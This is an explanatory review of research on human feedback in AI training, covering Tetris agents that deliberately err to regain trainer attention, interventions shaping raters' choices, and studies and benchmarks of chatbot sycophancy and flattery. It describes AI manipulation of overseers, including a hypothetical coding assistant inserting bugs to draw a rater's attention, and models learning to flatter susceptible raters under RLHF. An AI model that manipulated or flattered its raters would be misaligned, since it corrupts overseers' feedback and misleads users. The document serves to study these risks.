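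They had 79 students train Tetris agents in three groups. The 19 people in the greedy group had an ordinary TAMER agent, which always makes the move with the highest predicted reward. The 30 people in the reactive group had an agent that did the following before each move:

1. It calculated how often the trainer had recently given feedback, on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. It ranked the possible moves by predicted reward and picked out five of them: the best, the second best, the one a quarter of the way down, the middle one and the worst.
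3. It chose one of the five at random. The lower the feedback rate, the more likely it was to choose a bad one.

The feedback rate is a/b, where both numbers start at 0 and change after every move:

a ← 0.2a + 1 if the trainer gave feedback, or 0.2a if she did not
b ← 0.2b + 1

If the trainer has responded to every move for some time, a and b are both 1.25 and the rate is 1. If she then ignores one move, a falls to 0.25 and the rate drops to 0.2. Ignoring a second move lowers the rate to 0.04, and a single response then raises it to about 0.81. The agent therefore began to play badly almost as soon as the trainer stopped responding, and improved as soon as she pressed a key.

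If the reactive group gave more feedback than the greedy group, the timing of the mistakes might have drawn people back, or there might simply have been more mistakes to punish. The remaining 30 people, the yoked group, were included to separate these two explanations. Each was paired with someone in the reactive group, and the agent based its mistakes on the partner's feedback rate. A yoked agent therefore played badly on the same schedule as the partner's agent, whether or not its own trainer was paying attention. Any difference between the reactive and yoked groups should come from the link between a trainer's inattention and the agent's mistakes.

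Across all participants, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback, contrary to expectations. The greedy agents learned to play significantly better than the reactive agents (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024). The researchers tested all agents with the deliberate mistakes switched off, so the difference came from what the agents had learned.

Knox and colleagues then repeated the analysis with successful trainers only. They reasoned that a badly trained agent plays poorly even when it tries its best move, so its trainer would not notice a deliberate decline. They kept people whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines per game, and ignored the early part of training. In this subset, the reactive group gave the most feedback, followed by the yoked group and then the greedy group. The difference between the reactive and greedy groups was only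 marginally significant (p < 0.1).

Even this may be a selection effect. The filter kept 16 of the 19 people in the greedy group but only 10 of the 30 in each of the others, partly because removing one member of a pair meant removing the other. Training an agent that keeps making mistakes is presumably harder, and the people who manage it may press keys more often anyway. In that case, they would have given more feedback than the average greedy trainer whatever their agents did.

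The paper's introduction nevertheless says that tying bad moves to how often the trainer gives feedback makes feedback more frequent overall. The 2020 article by Li and colleagues repeats the finding without mentioning that it came from a subset. The experiment shows more firmly that deliberate mistakes made the agents worse.

Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for this. The first is that bad moves may have produced less useful lessons. To play well, an agent must tell the best move from the second best, and feedback on terrible moves does not help with that. It may even do harm, because the agent's simple predictor has only 46 features, and adjusting it to fit bad moves can make it less accurate about good ones. The second is that the mistakes may have frustrated trainers and made their feedback less careful. To separate the two, the researchers suggest replaying the recorded moves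 with scores from a fixed formula in place of the trainers' feedback. If the greedy agents still learned more, the choice of moves would explain the difference. The researchers had not yet run this test.

### Neither exploration nor exploitation

Reinforcement learning researchers usually sort an agent's actions into exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means taking the action the agent currently predicts is best, and exploration means trying another action to find out whether it is better. These categories cover the sensible options when a coded reward function supplies the scores, because the agent can gain only information about a move by making one it predicts will score badly.

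Knox and colleagues argue that the reactive agent's bad moves were neither exploitation nor exploration. They were not exploitation, because the agent expected them to earn less reward. They gave the agent some new information, as exploration does, but only incidentally. Their purpose was to change how often the trainer responded, so the agent would make a bad move even if it had already tried it many times. A coding assistant would be doing the same thing if it inserted an obvious bug after its rater had approved several edits without opening them. The bug would teach the assistant nothing about programming, but it might make the rater read the next edit.

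They think "manipulation" is the least speculative name for this, but they also consider two others. The bad moves could be communication, though the trainer may not have consciously understood any message. The moves could also be punishment for inattention, which is more plausible if the trainer cares how well the agent does. They point out that teachers and students normally influence each other, and that a good student teaches the teacher how to meet the student's needs.

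Knox and colleagues chose this influence when they wrote the rule that made the agent play worse after feedback dropped. The agent does not plan ahead, so it could not have discovered that mistakes attract attention. As a gentler alternative, the researchers suggest an agent that estimates its own confidence and calls on its trainer only when it is unsure what to do.

### Does it help to hide the fact that people are teaching?

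People may also train differently because of what they believe they are doing. Before the study of deliberate mistakes, Knox and colleagues told 27 students they were teaching a Tetris agent and another 30 they were critiquing a recording of one. Both groups' feedback actually trained an agent.

The researchers thought teachers might stop giving feedback once the agent played reasonably well, as the first TAMER trainers had, while critics would continue. If so, designers would get better agents by deceiving people. But the researchers also thought people who knew they were teaching might be more attentive.

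The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. A result that is not significant can mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The hypothesis of no difference predicted the agents' performance 4.28 times as well as a standard range of possible differences did, and the frequency of feedback 4.67 times as well. A factor above 3 usually counts as substantial evidence. Knox and colleagues headed their discussion "Honesty is still the best policy", since deceiving trainers is ethically questionable and in this case gained nothing.

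However, the instructions may have hidden a difference between the groups. The researchers told participants to press a key if the agent had made a good or a bad move, which applies to most moves, and both groups responded very often. This left people little room to give less feedback once they thought the agent had learned enough. For the study of deliberate mistakes, the researchers changed the instructions to ask for feedback only when participants felt it was necessary, and the rate fell. They did not repeat the comparison between teachers and critics with the new wording.

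## Can evaluators be influenced in ways that make their feedback more accurate?

Designers have used charts, leaderboards and deliberate mistakes mainly to get more feedback from trainers. There is also a good argument for trying to change the content of that feedback, though this sounds more sinister. A learning algorithm can misread even an honest and careful answer if it is built on a wrong assumption about how people arrive at their answers. For example, someone who writes 3/4 on a form may mean 3 April or 4 March. A note asking for the day first changes what some people write without changing the date they have in mind, so their answers are more likely to be read correctly.

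Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people turn what they want into choices when giving feedback, without changing what they want.

### What the algorithm assumes about a choice

A preference model is a formula for the chance that a person will choose one option over another, given what she values. The formula Christiano and colleagues used compares two clips' scores, and each score is the clip's partial return, the sum of the rewards the agent collects during it. Other researchers use regret, which is how much the agent's actions cost it compared with the best it could have done. In a game without chance events,

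regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most points the agent could still earn from a given position.

In the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, a van moves around a grid. Each move on ordinary road costs a point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50 and ends the game. Hitting a sheep loses 50 and also ends it. Suppose the van is six moves from its destination, so that V(start) is 50 − 6 = 44, and a rater compares two clips of three moves each:

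- In clip A, the van drives halfway to the destination. It loses 3 points and could still earn 47, so its regret is 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0.
- In clip B, it drives three squares the other way and finds a coin on the last one. It loses only 2 points, but from there it could earn at most 41, so its regret is 44 − (−2 + 41) = 5.

The rater should choose B 73% of the time if she judges by partial return, but A more than 99% of the time if she judges by regret.

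Most people would presumably choose A. An algorithm that assumes partial return must attribute their choice to the points collected in the clips. It might infer that coins are bad, or that squares near the destination are worth points in themselves. Earlier work by Knox and others found that regret fits people's choices better, but partial return is simpler to learn from, and much existing research relies on it. A designer who wants to use it can either accept that the algorithm will misread some choices or get people to judge clips by the points collected.

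The distinction between partial return and regret largely disappears when raters compare single replies from a language model, which is how most RLHF for these models works. It would matter more for a coding assistant that works for an hour. Suppose a rater compares recordings of two assistants' first ten minutes. One has patched several failing tests, while the other has fixed nothing yet but has found the fault behind all the failures. A rater judging by partial return would favour the first assistant, while one judging by regret would probably favour the second.

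### Three ways to change the choices

The researchers first taught participants the game's scoring rule. They therefore knew what participants were supposed to want, and could calculate which clip each preference model favoured. They then compared control groups with people who received one of three interventions:

- **Showing the quantities.** Participants saw each clip's points or its regret, with no instruction to use them. Designers could not normally do this, because it requires already knowing the reward function that the feedback is meant to reveal.
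- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised choosing by it, with corrections, before judging 50 pairs of clips.
- **Changing the question.** Controls answered "Which path do you prefer?" Others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage regret.

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the intended model, first for the controls and then for the people the researchers tried to influence.

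| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The group sizes for the first experiment seem to leave out a second round of data collection. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues posted in January 2025, the groups had 64, 65 and 50 people.

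All the increases in the table were statistically significant, but the tests treated every choice as independent evidence. Ten people making 50 choices each provide much less evidence than 500 people making one choice each. The researchers also replaced anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended with a sheep. In the same-game training experiment, these exclusions removed 9 of 19 controls and 9 of 19 people taught partial return, but only 1 of 11 taught regret, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

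The training experiment also cannot separate the effect of its lessons from the effect of changing the question. Trained participants answered "which path has the highest score so far?", or a similar question about the highest final score still possible, instead of saying which path they preferred. Those questions have correct answers, so some of the improvement may only show that people can do the arithmetic.

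### Closer to the model, but not always better

Choices that fit the algorithm's assumptions are useful only if the algorithm learns the right thing from them. To check this, the researchers fitted reward functions to the choices and measured how often those functions led to nearly perfect play. The interventions usually helped. But when people had learned to follow partial return in the van game, their choices led to nearly perfect play less often than the controls' choices did, even though they matched the partial return model much better.

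The choice of clips probably explains this. Most were three moves long. If the algorithm overvalues every move by 10 points, two three-move clips each gain 30 points and the predicted choice between them stays the same. But an agent that expects 9 points for every move has a reason never to reach the destination. Clips in which the van arrives early would expose the mistake, and the agents did much better when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind. Getting people to answer in the expected way therefore isn't enough if the clips they compare can't reveal such mistakes.

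The researchers also tested whether training carries over to a new task, since a developer can't teach raters the reward function that their feedback is supposed to reveal. Participants learned a preference model in the van game and then judged clips from a spaceship game with a different scoring rule. Those taught partial return followed it in the new game, but those taught regret matched it no more often than the controls did.

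Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing than the partial-return group, though its average was only 2.4 on a scale where 7 meant very difficult. The control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since they largely do so without lessons. The regret group's choices still led to better agents than the control group's did. Either the choices improved in a way the percentages don't measure, or the better agents were due to chance.

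Changing the question is the easiest intervention, but its effects were hard to predict. With the wording about decision-making, people's choices fit regret slightly better statistically, but a slightly lower percentage of them matched it. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so that a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to how well each clip turned out. The question barely had that effect, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret, which measures the quality of the decisions. Designers who reword a rater's question therefore need to test how people understand it.

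### People who know they are teaching an AI

The control groups in these experiments answered a plain question about what they preferred, but even those answers can depend on what people think they are for. Knox and colleagues found that Tetris trainers gave feedback about equally often whether or not they knew they were teaching. But Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people can choose differently when they know they are teaching.

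Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Participants received offers of $1 to $6 from people and from an AI. Some learned that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session. In this first experiment, which recruited 217 people, that group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the controls did (p = 0.01).

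People who expected to meet the AI might have rejected low offers to secure better ones for themselves later. To test this, a second experiment with 339 recruits included a group who were told that only other people would meet the AI. This group also rejected more low offers than the controls (p < 0.001), and about as many as people who expected to meet the AI themselves. They gave up little, since rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents in bonus pay. The training groups also saw a webcam icon reminding them that an AI was learning from their choices, and some may have played more fairly because they felt watched.

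Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five studies in which people changed their behaviour to teach an AI. Kool told GovTech that participants who returned two or three days later still played the same way, even after hearing that they were no longer training an AI.

Someone who accepts $2 in an ordinary game but rejects it when training an AI may be honest both times. She may want the $2 and also want AI systems to make fair offers. A developer has to decide which of these preferences the feedback should capture. Paid raters usually know that their answers will train a model, so they may choose the behaviour they think an AI should have rather than the behaviour they would enjoy. Such feedback could suit a developer deciding whether a coding assistant should delete files without asking, but it would be less useful for predicting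 which explanation a hurried programmer will like.

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's preferences also depend on what they believe the agent can do, and ask which beliefs would be best for them to have. In the driving example, moving towards the destination is valuable if the van will get there, but a rater who expects it to go off course might reasonably prefer the coin.

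### Feedback as a survey answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that human judgements in RLHF are better understood as survey measurements than as observations of stable preferences. Survey researchers have long known that wording affects answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) notes that people answer differently when asked whether a government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them, and that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. Some of the online platform operators cited in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) often got significantly different answers when they asked users whether a post made them angry and whether it would make people angry.

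Sometimes a rater has no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such cases from preferences that people form on the spot, and from disagreements about what a question means. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. In the paper's analysis of two datasets, dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent answers were therefore not just random errors that cancelled out.

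Ghafouri and colleagues think people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. To check whether a preference is stable, they suggest asking the person again later and rewording the question. If a rater rejects a crashing program every time, however the question is worded, the developer can be fairly confident about what she wants. If her choice between two polite refusals changes with the wording, she may have no natural preference that a better interface could uncover.

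D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) note in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that raters receive instructions on what counts as good behaviour before they start. They argue that current practice falls short of survey standards, for example in how developers define the population whose views they measure. By this account, developers already influence raters deliberately, but often without the checks a survey researcher would apply.

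### What if the algorithm asks the wrong question?

Helping raters fit an algorithm's assumptions may hide things they care about. In the same-game training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale where 7 meant always. The average was 6.3 among people who had learned regret and 4.2 among those who had learned partial return. The partial return group was evidently giving some answers they did not agree with.

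In a game, researchers can catch any resulting harm by checking the agent against the known scoring rule, but a coding assistant has no such rule. Suppose its developer trains raters to prefer whichever edit passes more tests. A rater who also wants code that her colleagues can read will learn to ignore readability when she rates. The reward model may then predict her choices very accurately, and the developer may take this as evidence that the model has captured what she wants. The preference data would not reveal the mistake because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, it typically contains only the prompts, the candidate answers and the choices.

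Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not address this objection directly, but their paper suggests a reply. They aim to change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves, and every interface affects that expression anyway. They also propose collecting separate sets of answers under different preference models, which together provide more information than a single set. For example, answers based on partial return can teach an algorithm that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while answers based on regret can teach it that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

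The claim that people's wishes stay the same is easiest to accept in a game where the researchers supplied the goal. It is less certain for values that raters bring with them, especially since Treiman and colleagues' participants kept playing differently after the training ended. No interface is neutral, but some leave out more than others. Collecting several kinds of answer is the better defence, because it can recover what a single rule excludes. A developer could ask the coding rater which edit works better now and, separately, which one she would rather maintain. This would take more of her time, but when her answers differ, the developer would learn that she cares about more than passing tests.

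## Does flattery raise the ratings an AI system gets?

If the coding assistant praises a rater's question, she may score its edit higher, even though the praise has no bearing on the edit's quality. Flattery is praise that doesn't depend on the merit of what the person did. It is one form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or validate people regardless of the facts. Researchers tested flattery by computers in the 1990s, but most recent experiments test agreement, which may not have the same effect.

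### Praise from a machine that cannot judge

B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass published the founding experiment, *Silicon Sycophants*, in 1997. They had 41 people play a guessing game with a computer. Players suggested questions that would help the program tell one animal from another, and the computer commented on their suggestions. One group received praise and believed the program had evaluated their work. Another received praise after the researchers told them the comments had nothing to do with what they wrote. The rest received neutral comments.

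Compared with people who got neutral comments, the flattered people felt better, thought they had done better, and rated both the computer and the interaction higher. Their answers resembled those of people who believed the praise was sincere. So telling a rater that a system's compliments are automatic may not stop them from affecting her scores.

The groups had only about 14 people each. In a larger study in 2004, Daniel Johnson, John Gardner and Janet Wiles gave 158 students the same three kinds of feedback. They found the effect among students with a lot of computer experience but not among those with little. If the same is true of AI systems, experience will not protect professional overseers from flattery.

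Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney asked in 1999 whether people are polite to computers. In their first study, 30 people did a task with a computer and then answered questions about how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings than the others, as people do when the person asking is the one whose work they are rating. A second study, with another 30 people and computers that talked, gave the same result.

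This politeness may have faded. Evelien Heyselaar repeated an early experiment from the same line of research and reported in 2023 that people no longer treated a desktop computer like a person. She suggested that people treat a technology this way only while it is new, and chatbots are still new.

Raters' politeness and an AI system's flattery would distort training differently. In the RLHF formula, the predicted choice depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so politeness that raises both scores equally has no effect, but a compliment in only one reply does. If two replies are equally good and a compliment adds 0.2 to the score of one, raters will pick that one 55% of the time instead of 50%. Politeness does more damage when people rate a single reply in a chat window, because raters who are reluctant to give low scores make bad replies harder to identify.

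### Chatbots that take the user's side

The best-known recent evidence concerns people who ask a chatbot about their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approved of what a user had done or planned to do. They used requests for advice, stories from a Reddit forum where members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

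The article reports that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but this figure is a gap in percentage points. A table in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives the underlying numbers for the requests for advice. Among replies that clearly took a side, humans approved 39.1% of the time and the models between 77.2% and 94.3%. The models averaged 87.4%, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. On the Reddit stories the gap was 51 points, and the models approved of 47% of the harmful acts. The 49 seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, although the harmful acts had no human replies for comparison.

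These rates leave out replies that were neutral or approved only implicitly, which made up more than half of every model's replies to the requests for advice. When the researchers counted all the replies, two of the 11 models no longer gave explicit approval clearly more often than humans did.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how approval affects those who receive it. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of the Reddit disputes and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified, and to stay polite and empathetic in both cases.

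The two groups in the live chat differed. Participants gave most answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and rated trust from 0 to 7.

| What participants reported | Approving chatbot compared with disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | 0.46 points higher |
| Trust in its competence | 0.43 points higher |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.45 points higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 0.61 points higher |
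| Belief that they had been in the right | 1.03 points higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 0.49 points lower |

The study measured ratings, trust and what people said they would do. Although its title includes the word "dependence", it did not observe whether anyone came back. The effect on quality ratings is modest. A rough calculation from the effect's confidence interval suggests that a random person from the approving group would rate the replies higher than a random person from the disapproving group about 59% of the time.

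Some of that difference may be a penalty for criticism rather than a reward for approval. The disapproving chatbot was instructed to find fault whatever the person had done, so it was not an honest adviser. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also tested the effect of agreement about who was right, and did not isolate the effect of compliments.

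One of the experiments with imagined disputes resembles Fogg and Nass's. The researchers showed everyone a reply written by an AI but told some participants that a person had written it. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the reply's approval changed their view of the dispute about as much either way. In the live chat, people apparently did not notice that the approving chatbot was taking their side. Of those who talked to it, 7% spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one.

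### When more agreement does not help

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that agrees with people even more than current products do is more popular. The study had 1,510 participants and covered 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much of $3 to give a stranger. Each participant faced ten of the decisions. They first said which way they were leaning, then chose either alone or after chatting with a chatbot for about three minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated ordinary consumer products. The other was also instructed to help people feel confident in their initial leaning.

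The main outcome was what people decided. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap to 0.81, even though 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the person's initial leaning. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the arguments favoured that leaning, and the gap was about the same as without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people further apart.

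The researchers think people learn something from the chatbot's arguments and allow for its usual bias. When a decision had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people slightly more accurate. A rater used to compliments may discount them in the same way, but she would be easier to sway if a new version flattered her more than she expected.

After each chat, participants also rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use it again for a later decision. The researchers acted on one of these choices for 1% of participants, so the choices had some consequence, unlike the intentions people stated in Cheng and colleagues' study. The more sycophantic chatbot did slightly worse on every measure. Participants found it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for it again, although this difference was only marginally significant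 (p < 0.10). The model made a larger difference than sycophancy did, as participants asked for GPT-5.2 again 5.6 percentage points more often than for the older GPT-4o.

These results can be consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues because the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that already leaned towards the user with one that leaned further. Ratings might rise steeply as a chatbot stops criticising people, then level off or fall as it starts to agree with everything they say. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current products may already be close to the level of flattery users like best. The subject could matter too, since people probably want reassurance about a quarrel with a sister more than about an investment.

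Conlon and Schwardmann also had a language model read 10,019 conversations, list the arguments the chatbot raised, and rate its agreement and its flattery on separate scales from 1 to 9. The balance of arguments was the best predictor of how far a chat moved people's decisions, and flattery was the worst. But the experiment cannot show whether agreement or flattery made the chatbot slightly less popular, because the extra instruction increased both in all 30 tasks.

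*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, some chatbots in the third experiment gave one-sided facts, while others only validated people's views or disagreed with them. Validation made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts changed people's attitudes. Similarly, validation might make an overseer rate the coding assistant more generously, and a one-sided summary could change what she believes about the assistant's edit.

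People could also say they prefer an agreeable chatbot but talk more with one that challenges them. In that case, training on ratings would favour the agreeable chatbot, while training on participation would favour the challenging one.

### Telling flattery from deserved praise and empathy

"Great work!" is flattery only if the work was not great, so counting compliments is not enough. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, instead estimate how much praise a contribution deserves and subtract that from the praise the model gave. Their measure, SyPr, uses four quantities:

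- P is the praise in the reply, added up over its sentences and weighted by intensity.
- V is the quality of the person's contribution, from 0 to 1.
- E is the quality one would expect from that person, also from 0 to 1.
- W is the praise the contribution deserves.

W = α / (1 + e^−(b + c(V − E)))

excess praise = P − W, or 0 if the reply contains less praise than deserved

Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve the same simple sum, so V is 1 for each. If E is 0.2 for the child and 0.95 for the engineer, the child beats expectations by 0.8 and the engineer by only 0.05. The child deserves more praise, so an enthusiastic reply that suits her may be excessive for the engineer. The researchers calculate this separately for praise of the person, the process and the result. They chose the constants α, b and c to fit the labels that two of them had given to 1,000 replies.

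Those judgements are partly a matter of taste. Two experienced schoolteachers labelled replies independently. They agreed moderately well with each other (κ = 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but less well with the authors (0.45 on average). SyPr still matched the authors' labels much better than a language model did when given a general request to judge the praise.

Empathy is different from flattery, because a reply can acknowledge someone's frustration without agreeing with them or praising them. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team lead who is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and wants to accuse him of doing it deliberately. A good reply acknowledges the anger and points out that a missed deadline does not prove intent. A reply that calls the complaint proof of exceptional leadership is flattery, even if it is right about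 the evidence. The FIGS test scores sycophancy and the handling of feelings separately. Separate scores matter because instructing models to put accuracy first made them less sycophantic but also more likely to ignore or misrepresent what people felt.

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. The scale's eight statements cover uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Chatbots that seemed more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic, so a developer who rewards apparent empathy may be rewarding sycophancy too.

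Of the three groups of statements, excitement was associated with favourable opinions of the chatbot, while obsequiousness, which includes excessive flattery and eagerness to please, was associated with unfavourable ones. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. These are correlations, but they suggest that obvious flattery may lower a system's ratings and an enthusiastic tone may raise them.

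### How current models score

The three measures in the table below all come from 2026, but they cover different things. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far a model's expressed confidence in a claim follows the user's, in log-odds. It covers agreement about facts but not praise. A score of 0 means the user's opinion makes no difference, and 100 means the model's confidence moves as far as the user's.

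| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| SyPr: replies with excessive praise (4 models) | 12.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3%, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| FIGS: conversations with a sycophantic failure (8 models) | 26.2%, Grok 4.6 | 64.4%, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Pander Score in conversation (flagship models) | about 0, Claude Fable 5 | 28, GLM-5.2 |

A 28 means, for example, that if GLM-5.2 gives a claim a 50% chance when the user seems undecided, it would typically express about 65% confidence when the user seems 90% sure.

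Pulipaka and colleagues wrote the FIGS scenarios to provoke sycophancy, and a simulated user kept up the pressure over five messages, so the failure rates do not show how often users meet sycophancy in everyday use. GPT-6 Astra failed in 27.4% of conversations, close to the lowest rate in the test. Giving way under pressure was the most common failure. Disproportionate praise, criticism or blame occurred in 16% of conversations on average. Nearly all the failures (94%) came after the first reply, so a rater who sees only that reply would miss most of them.

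Excessive praise also depends heavily on the subject. Vennemeyer and colleagues found it in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to moral reasoning but only 0.3% of its replies to chemistry answers. Models seem to flatter less when an answer is clearly right or wrong. If so, a coding assistant would be more likely to give undeserved praise when someone asks about a program's design than when a test has just failed.

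Agreement may be the greater risk for such an assistant, because its users mostly give it instructions. When Botas and colleagues built a doubtful claim into a task instead of a conversation, every model deferred more. Claude Fable 5's deference score rose from about 0 to 19, and the flagship models scored between 17 and 70.

Newer models are not clearly improving. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including several from 2026, and each one, on average, raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024. Developers do sometimes decide that a model is too sycophantic, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

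### Ordinary users and professional raters

None of these experiments tested people whose job is to rate or audit AI systems. Cheng and colleagues, Conlon and Schwardmann, and Rehani and colleagues recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Some participants may also label data for AI companies, but the first two teams asked them to act as users seeking advice, and Rehani and colleagues asked for their impressions of a chatbot.

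The findings apply most directly to systems that learn from their own users. When someone clicks a thumbs-up after a chat, the rater is also the person the chatbot has just agreed with. Cursor's users likewise judge the edit suggestions they receive.

A contractor who compares two replies is often reading a conversation between a model and somebody else. In 2002 the psychologist Roos Vonk reported that people who are flattered like the flatterer more than onlookers do. Rehani and colleagues' participants were also onlookers, and they tended to think less of chatbots that seemed obsequious. Seeing two replies side by side should also make a compliment in one more noticeable. But contractors who write their own prompts are the target of any flattery, and those who judge hundreds of replies may have little attention left to spot it.

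A developer could cheaply test whether flattery raises ratings by giving raters pairs of identical edits, one of which comes with a compliment. If raters choose the edit with the compliment more than half the time, flattery is raising its ratings. The developer could then add small bugs to that edit to see how serious a fault the compliment can outweigh.

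## Does training on human approval teach a model to manipulate?

Suppose the developer runs that test, finds that compliments do sway raters, and trains the next version of the coding assistant on those ratings. The training objective then has an influence incentive, meaning the system can score higher by changing the person who scores it. The incentive is a property of the objective, so it exists before the model has learned anything. Whether the model learns to act on it depends on who gives the ratings and how else the model could earn good ones.

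### An incentive without an intention

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 users rate a chatbot's replies. Flattery raises the approval of 20 susceptible users by 0.5 each and lowers everyone else's by 0.1, because most people find it irritating. If the chatbot flatters everyone, it gains 20 × 0.5 = 10 and loses 980 × 0.1 = 98, a net loss of 88. If it flatters only the 20, it gains 10 and loses nothing. Training on approval therefore discourages flattering everyone but rewards learning which users to flatter.

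A model can learn to manipulate people without anyone designing it to and without having any goals. During training it produces varied replies, some of which happen to be flattering, and the algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely in similar conversations. If susceptible users tend to write in a recognisable way, flattery becomes more likely after messages of that kind. The model doesn't need to plan, because flattery is rewarded in the very next rating. Even a learner that ignores later rewards, as a TAMER agent does, could learn to flatter.

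Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how strong this push is. They analyse the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores but penalises the model for straying from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here r is the reply's reward, and β sets how hard training pursues reward. If every flattering reply earns g more than every plain one, this simplifies to

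new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(βg)

Suppose 10% of the chatbot's replies are flattering at first, and β is 5. For susceptible users g is 0.5, so the odds rise about twelvefold and 58% of replies become flattering. For everyone else g is −0.1, and the share of flattering replies falls to 6%. If nothing in the conversations distinguished the two groups, the result would depend only on the average g, which is −0.088, and about 7% of replies to everyone would be flattering.

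The formula also shows that this kind of training amplifies what a model already does. If the chatbot never flattered anyone, the algorithm would have no flattery to reinforce.

### Which way do the rewards point?

In practice, g depends on what raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues study replies to users who state a false belief, where the model can either agree with the user or correct them. They show that a reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly favours agreement on average only if the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction are positive.

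Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided choices, so raters who usually prefer agreement can still produce a reward model that favours correction when a few corrections are very convincing. Suppose they choose an agreeable reply over each of nine corrections 55% of the time, but over a tenth, unusually clear correction only 2% of the time. The log-odds of choosing agreement are 0.2 for each of the nine and −3.9 for the tenth. The average is about −0.2, so corrections get more reward overall.

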